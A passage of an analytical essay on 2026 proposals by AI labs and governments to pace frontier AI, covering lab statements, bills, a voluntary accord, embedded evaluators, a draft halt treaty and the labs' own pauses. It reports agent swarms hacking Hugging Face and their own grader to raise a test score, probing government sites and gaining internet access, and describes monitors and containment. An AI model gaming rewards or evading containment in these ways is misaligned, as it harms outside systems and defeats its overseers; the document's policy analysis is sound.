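By June, Amodei wanted specific laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment". A public agency or government-licensed private organizations could do the testing. Amodei also wanted protection against officials using this power arbitrarily or to favor their political allies.

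This would be a binding obligation if Congress enacted it, and a much stronger one than any company's own policy. But it covers only deployment, so if a model failed the test for automated research, the government could keep it from the public while its developer could still use it to build the next model. Amodei acknowledged that AI might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than like airplanes, and that tougher measures might then be necessary, but he didn't think "we should get ahead of ourselves."

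A request for a law counts as a wish on the scale. Anthropic did publish a legislative proposal with the essay, and Amodei wrote that the company intended to back it with substantial money. That stated intention counts as a prediction, which outsiders can eventually check.

### The July statement and Altman's "may"

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported on July 30 that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to adapt to the new capabilities. This is weaker than a prediction, since Altman could say it and never slow down. OpenAI had already gone further than his statement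 by pausing some training without having promised to.

The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out in the same weeks. Its premise is that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The AI Daily Brief reported that Amodei and several companies' chief scientists and co-founders signed it. The signers only asked the government for help with those tools, so this statement also expresses a wish rather than a pledge.

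Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suspected the signers were wary of the government they were addressing. The Trump administration had just spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, including Anthropic's. Some signers were blunter individually. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival depended on a coordinated slowdown.

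### September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on a Saturday morning, seven weeks before the midterm elections. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned, warning of the threat to humanity, and members of Congress were begging the House speaker to stay in session and act on AI. Berkowitz wrote an hour-by-hour account of what followed.

| Time (Eastern) | Who | What he wrote | What he offered to do |
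|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Admit embedded evaluators |
| 11:00 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Admit evaluators too, as he said in the following days |
| 7:00 p.m. | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" | Nothing |

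Musk's reply was surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. The same day, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

Amodei said he had changed his mind about speed because recursive self-improvement was starting to happen and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

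He thought earlier calls for a pause were premature. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying for alignment, and that slowing down to align them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two was worth having.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

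1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

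ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

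Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to the first step, so that promise doesn't depend on anyone else. The company kept it, and evaluators had started work by November. But the promise concerns who may watch the work, and Anthropic could keep it even if the work sped up. The two steps that would slow the work were only wishes. Amodei was open that by pacing he meant companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, rather than a halt.

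None of the four statements that day committed a company to slowing any of its training, although Axios's headline described the chief executives as hitting the brakes. Berkowitz himself was more careful than the headline and wondered whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

### Is a pause desirable or not?

Two later statements by Amodei seem to contradict each other. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he still thought "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". On December 6 he posted on X that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause unilaterally, "but if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "we should do it". He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long, but wrote that "we should try" (quoted in International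 Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026).

"Infeasible" and "very low" are reasonably consistent, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with "we should do it". In November he gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed that people could build it safely. If China verifiably stopped as well, the first reason would mostly disappear, but the second would remain, because a global pause delays new medicines just as much as a national one. The deciding factor seems to be time for research. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he expected a global pause to give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

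The two positions are consistent if "pausing" in November meant a pause without China. Read literally, though, the November sentence covers any pause, which contradicts the December position. The December version is closer to what Favaro and Clark had written in June. Most likely, the November sentence was too sweeping and Amodei's view hardly changed. In the same December post, he called a "global slowdown" more realistic than a pause. In the slowdown he described, democracies would regulate their own developers, while export controls and better security would hold China back. China would also restrain itself somewhat, because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat.

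The December statement, "we should do it", is a conditional wish on the scale. It is slightly weaker than the June statement, "we expect that we would", although it sounds firmer.

Amodei made a much stronger statement in parentheses in the November essay. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Read generously, this is a conditional promise, and it doesn't mention rivals or China. In February the company had removed its promise to pause alone, arguing that doing so could make the world less safe. The November statement is compatible with that removal, because a careful company staying in the race doesn't help much if nobody can build AI safely.

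Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if its leaders came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. They could conclude that their present methods don't work, or that a particular model is dangerous, and still believe that someone will find a better method. Hardly any single failure could refute a belief about what is possible in principle. Critics who hold the no-building version of the absolute standard object to building while nobody *knows how* to do it safely, and Amodei's promise doesn't cover that situation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve everyone's behavior.

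OpenAI published a similar statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", but it is a preference between two outcomes, and a company that believes it can stay in control never has to choose between them. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

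The post proposes shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Adding those three things could make the proposal a binding obligation.

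Altman repeated the idea on a podcast released on December 6. According to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had reached the conclusion with regret. He wasn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, so he thought there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as adding that these limits mattered more than letting everybody use new models before the labs use them for automated research. He was arguing about which rule to have, and OpenAI hadn't promised to follow either one unilaterally.

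### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics immediately criticized the July statement as regulatory capture, virtue signaling, and naivety about China. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, such as safety requirements that established companies can afford but newcomers can't. Critics also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could, in theory, stop itself.

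David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, took up that last complaint late on September 12, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

Sacks's dare is effective rhetoric but a poor test of sincerity, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still think that slowing down alone achieves nothing, as the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma showed. Sacks had also spent that Saturday promoting the argument that slowing down lets China catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he thought harmful. If they had accepted, he could have attacked them for slowing down.

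Altman came closest to accepting the dare. He welcomed federal standards but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. In November, OpenAI argued that cautious labs need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, and said it had already paused some of its work in September "at a real competitive cost". Amodei's September essay mentioned the accusation as one of those Anthropic faces for supporting regulation. In November he announced several steps that the company would take alone, including a short waiting period and a delay to some training. Both companies had therefore acted without a law by the end of the year, which doesn't fit the crudest version of the accusation.

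Dave Karpf's version of the charge is better because it doesn't assume anyone is lying. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is worried but argues that his moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He notes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic listed on November 19, while OpenAI waited. Karpf also criticizes Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. On the scale, Amodei used an example from the fourth step to describe a promise on the third.

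The charge fits some of the proposals much better than others. Mandatory testing above a computing threshold exempts small companies, though it adds costs for anyone trying to reach the frontier. An industry-wide speed limit is more suspicious because it tends to preserve the current ranking of companies, and in September Karpf thought Anthropic was winning. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but a cynic could cite it as evidence for the charge. Even so, a speed limit could benefit both the public and the leading company, and whether it would depends on the details.

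### What the companies asked lawmakers for

Transformer reports that big tech and AI companies spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025. Meta spent $26.3 million, Google $13.1 million and OpenAI $3 million. These figures cover every subject on which the companies lobbied, so they can't show whether any of the money went toward slowing AI down or preventing rules that would slow it.

Anthropic's positions on particular bills are more informative. Amodei says the company supported three state laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He also publicly fought the 2025 attempt in Congress to block state AI regulation without a federal law to replace it. That record counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted regulation only for show. But Amodei describes the state laws as transparency measures, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and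 tests and report serious incidents. A developer can fully comply with a disclosure law without slowing its training.

In October, someone gave the press a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and one reaction was "viscerally angry". Anthropic said it would revise the text. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that a company known for promoting safety was now on the defensive.

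Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He wrote that the ideas in the September essay were so new that his team was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy. That is a fair excuse for leaving out a speed limit Amodei had first proposed only a few weeks earlier, but it doesn't answer the complaint about what the draft did contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it to be asking for what the bill contains. He thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering this one in September.

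The November essay reads partly like a correction. Amodei asked for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that federal rules should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to go further, and that a company that complied with them should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points, and Mowshowitz, a demanding reader, strongly agreed with Amodei on both. Amodei also backed three bills on chips, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The bills would mainly restrain China, which he thinks would give democracies room to slow down, but they would also handicap some of Anthropic's competitors.

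On December 7, Amodei said that he hadn't read the leaked draft and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, he was asking the public for a slowdown while his staff were offering Congress draft legislation that didn't include one.

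## Pauses that wait for governments and verification

A developer that promises to pause if the law requires it has promised very little, because it would have to obey the law anyway. Suppose Corvid Labs announces, "We will stop training frontier models if governments require everyone to stop." If Congress passes such a law, Corvid has to stop with or without the announcement. A treaty would have the same effect more slowly, since it binds the countries that sign it, and each then needs a law to bind its own companies.

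The pledge can do some good before the law exists if it commits Corvid to campaign for a halt or to let inspectors practice in its data centers. Its effect also depends on which governments Corvid is waiting for. Congress could stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI on its own. An agreement among democracies could add countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply the machines and factories used to make most advanced chips. Neither would stop DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amodei's condition in December was a verifiable global pause that included China, so an act of Congress could force Anthropic to stop without meeting that condition.

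### What Congress could order

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and contains no binding federal safety standards.

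The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, most directly regulates more than the release of models. Government evaluators inside each company would test models before internal use and before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could hold developers to limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI models can finish keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time.

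None of this is close to becoming law. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that senators didn't expect movement on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that month to let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three December bills leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

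Amodei has at least asked for a power that could be used against his own company. In June he proposed a way to block deployment, and by November he had extended the proposal to internal training and use. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubted that anyone could avoid contested judgment calls, given how poor the science of risk assessment is. He supported the idea anyway because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

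### The White House Accord

What the developers actually signed in 2026 was much weaker. On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their companies agreed to four layers of control:

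1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

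None of the four layers requires a company to stop training, even if the auditor finds something alarming. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for a company that falls short. Companies also appeared to be free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

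Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is not much use if executives ignore it, which is a reason to want the outside auditor and the board committee as well. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". It mentions possible future laws, and the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

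### What an inspector would have to see

If a law or treaty orders a halt and Corvid stops, Corvid will want to know whether Egret, a rival in another country, has stopped too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses this problem and includes a full draft treaty.

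Large training runs are the easiest activity to detect, because they need thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and a building full of them uses a lot of electricity. Governments can combine sales records, power data, whistleblowers and spying to find most of the big sites. But some chips still reach buyers who aren't supposed to have them. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about allegations that its chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he hadn't known.

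Finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for. A data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers. Scher and colleagues would like tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to tell the difference, but these are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by not installing an update. Until the mechanisms work, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

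Algorithmic research is much harder to observe, since a better training method can start as an idea and a small experiment. Scher and colleagues are hopeful because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, and governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. That seems workable when a well-known researcher suddenly stops publishing, but less convincing for a state laboratory whose staff would go to prison for talking.

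The internal use of existing models may be the hardest to check. If Egret uses 10,000 copies of a finished model to search for better algorithms, someone monitoring its chips would see only that it was running a finished model, which the halt allows. An inspector would have to read Egret's internal records to learn what the copies were working on.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could read those records. In September, Amodei called them "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders need to be there before a model is finished. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then, a misaligned model could already have worked inside the company for months, and it might have tried to corrupt its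 successor. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents supports its argument, since it happened long before any final test could have caught them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to other organizations, including Hugging Face.

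The terms of outside review have improved. Under an earlier arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it neither vetoed nor redacted it. For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Outsiders learned from this disclosure that Anthropic had redacted so much.

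Those redactions would matter less for a pause than for pacing, which is what the companies are offering. METR could report that no large training run was under way without revealing much of commercial value. But to show that a company had slowed down, METR would have to publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic wants to keep from its rivals.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the arrangement is close to a sham. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially, but that rule doesn't cover friendships. Even so, METR has published an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic, that it was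 plausible the company had already crossed its AI research threshold.

Gyges's other complaints are stronger. METR has too few people, since six can't follow everything that happens at a company whose models write most of its code. Anthropic can also revoke whatever authority METR has. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

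An evaluator at Anthropic can't see what happens at Google, let alone in a Chinese data center. A joint pause would require every developer to have evaluators its rivals trust. American companies might agree on METR, an American nonprofit, but it is hard to imagine the Chinese government letting it inspect DeepSeek, or the US government trusting a Chinese evaluator's findings.

### A draft treaty

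The MIRI draft relies on governments instead. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of a council that runs the agreement. Each could also check the other's compliance independently. Article I of the draft would bar countries from permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This is much broader than a ban on superintelligence itself and would also stop the next ordinary model.

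The draft turns that principle into limits on computing power, which it measures by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are so strict that nobody could even repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialized AI for uses such as self-driving cars.

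Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The limit is this low so that a secret group with fewer chips couldn't reach the prohibited level quickly. As a rough calculation, if each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach it.

Better algorithms would undermine this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, the work that took two years on those 16 chips would take one twenty-seventh of the time, or less than a month. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts research as well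 as training, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods.

A country that stayed out of the coalition would lose access to AI chips. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project, presumably including sabotage or force. The halt might last for decades. Conditions for lifting it could include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment and an established consensus that the field's methods work for superintelligence.

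Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful technology, hurt industry, end the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Inspections might leak secrets. Because countries would keep their existing chips, a country that left the agreement might be able to build something dangerous quickly. A different approach to AI that used far less computing power could make the limits useless. They also call many of their thresholds guesses and concede that the political will for a treaty doesn't yet exist.

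The most serious problem has grown since 2025, when they argued that the halt had to come before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which requires far more intrusive checks. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had reached its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A treaty modeled on this draft would now probably need those checks.

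### OpenAI's global body

OpenAI's June post proposing an international organization, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), mentions slowing frontier development but not pausing it. A body that could order a slowdown might in principle order a complete stop, but Altman and Pachocki don't say who would belong to it, who would decide when it should act, or what would happen to a developer that refused. The MIRI draft specifies all three, even if many people will dislike its terms.

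OpenAI has been clearer about membership elsewhere. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that in May OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, supported a body led by the United States with China as a member. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that in July Altman proposed a forum that would set standards, analyze risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Access to AI is a sensible incentive to join, similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology. But a forum could do all three things without having the power to stop anyone.

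The June post also names building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment research needs such a system. An automated researcher would also do the most to make a later halt hard to verify.

### How much time the American lead allows

Simple arithmetic supports Amodei's point that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead permits. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese developers carry on at full speed. After a year the Americans have made six months of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead is gone and the slowdown has delayed the frontier by six months. At three-quarters speed the lead would last two years, but the total delay would still be six months. As long as Chinese developers don't slow down, an American slowdown can't delay the frontier by more than the original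 lead.

Six months is a reasonable guess at that lead, though nobody knows the figure. In answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) estimated that DeepSeek-R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. Scher and colleagues also thought a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months. The lead in hardware is larger. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

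Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than a six-month lead allows, so he combines pacing with export controls on chips. If those controls and better security slowed Chinese progress by 25%, American developers could run at half speed for two years before losing the lead, which would give them a full extra year. *America First*, a commentary, suggests that Chinese progress might slow even without these measures if much of it depends on the public abilities of American models. Its author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure it.

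People also use the China argument against rules that would barely affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. A long pause by one country would affect it more, but even Pause AI, an unusually radical group, mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

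Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any realistic lead would allow. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. If the American lead is six months, as estimated, a two-month pause would use up a third of it. That is a significant loss for a signal that might not work, though the United States would keep most of its lead.

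### Whether China would agree

There is little evidence about what China would accept. Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026. Before a follow-up dialogue in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both sides to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development. It expected no treaty, and reports conflicted on whether AI was on the agenda. Xi visited the United States later that month, and the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded.

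A hotline is useful, but a country can report accidents over it without slowing its AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban that August, but they had already spent years negotiating the ban. There have been no comparable negotiations to accompany the AI hotline.

China has reasons both to accept and to refuse a halt. A halt would keep it in second place, and its government might suspect that this was the purpose. But China would also gain, because a halt would stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first. The United States would be giving up its lead, so its government may be harder to persuade. Basu describes Trump as increasingly treating American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

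As far as anyone outside government knows, the United States has never offered China a verified halt, so the prediction that China would never agree is untested, though it may well be correct. The Center for American Progress thought it would be "far more foolish not to test that opening", and testing it would require little, since negotiators can talk while both countries keep building. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Both governments could then use this work if a frightening incident changed their minds.

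### What a developer can do about the odds

If Corvid puts the chance of a global halt at 2%, it will almost certainly never have to act on its promise to join one. If governments do agree to a halt, the law will require Corvid to stop anyway. The pledge therefore matters only as far as it changes that chance. If Corvid's money, lobbying and technical help could raise the chance to 4%, they would contribute much more than the promise itself.

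A large developer can try in several ways to bring about the government action and verification its pause depends on. It could let American and foreign inspectors practice on one of its data centers, to find out whether they can tell training from ordinary use. It could also fund work on tamper-resistant chips or lobby for a bill that covers internal training and use. Anthropic's promised research on verification and Amodei's support for a power to block training count as some effort, although the company's leaked draft bill did not include a slowdown.

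Developers can also make a verifiable treaty less likely by carrying on as usual. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find and the more likely AI is to be speeding up its own development. A company that spends the next two years automating AI research while it waits for a treaty makes that treaty harder to verify.

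## The pauses of 2026 and how much time they gained

While OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments to slow everyone down, each also stopped some of its own work. No law or treaty required this, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

| Pause | Cause | What stopped | What went on | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a new model looked dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's decision, after it tightened security and monitoring |
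| OpenAI, September 20 | A research model got limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Work on other models | 11 days | OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | Research, including work on existing models | At least six weeks | Anthropic's decision that it meets its new standard |
| Anthropic, November | Safety work had to keep up with development | General release of new advanced models | Development inside the company | Open | Anthropic's decision |

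Two kinds of training appear in the table. In pretraining, a new model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The summer pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The break-in was an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. It was possible only because the agents were willing to cheat, they could reach the internet, and nobody stopped them in time.

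OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes work on all of these weaknesses. Before the attack, the company mainly monitored internal use of its models and its largest reinforcement learning runs. It didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools, so a test could presumably go unmonitored. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code and then reviewed the paused jobs one by one.

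OpenAI paused reinforcement learning partly because of the attack and partly because of early evidence about Astra, a model it was still developing. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety framework calls Critical. The summer pause is therefore the closest thing in 2026 to a pause triggered by a model's capabilities, although the attack was also needed to bring it about.

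The two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Other research continued, but on August 18 OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra that the company hadn't yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did estimate that the new monitoring, which continues after the pause, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored.

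The monitoring included a small pause rule. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. According to Fortune (2026), if staff can't determine within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately. This rule is better designed than most public pledges because it sets a deadline and requires a pause when staff are unsure. But a swarm of hacking agents could do a lot in an hour. Staff would also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes isn't always an accurate account of its goals.

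### The September halt

The new controls didn't prevent another incident. On September 20, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that agents had behaved in unexpected ways and that the pause was the company's second in three months.

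OpenAI resumed on October 1. Three days earlier, it had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. So it restarted training before finishing the rules it thought training should follow. That may have been reasonable if the problem was narrow and OpenAI had fixed it, but only OpenAI judged whether it had.

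The lasting change was to how OpenAI trains its models. In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that frontier models would no longer go online during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Under the August procedure, however, staff might take an hour to give that order.

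### Anthropic's delay

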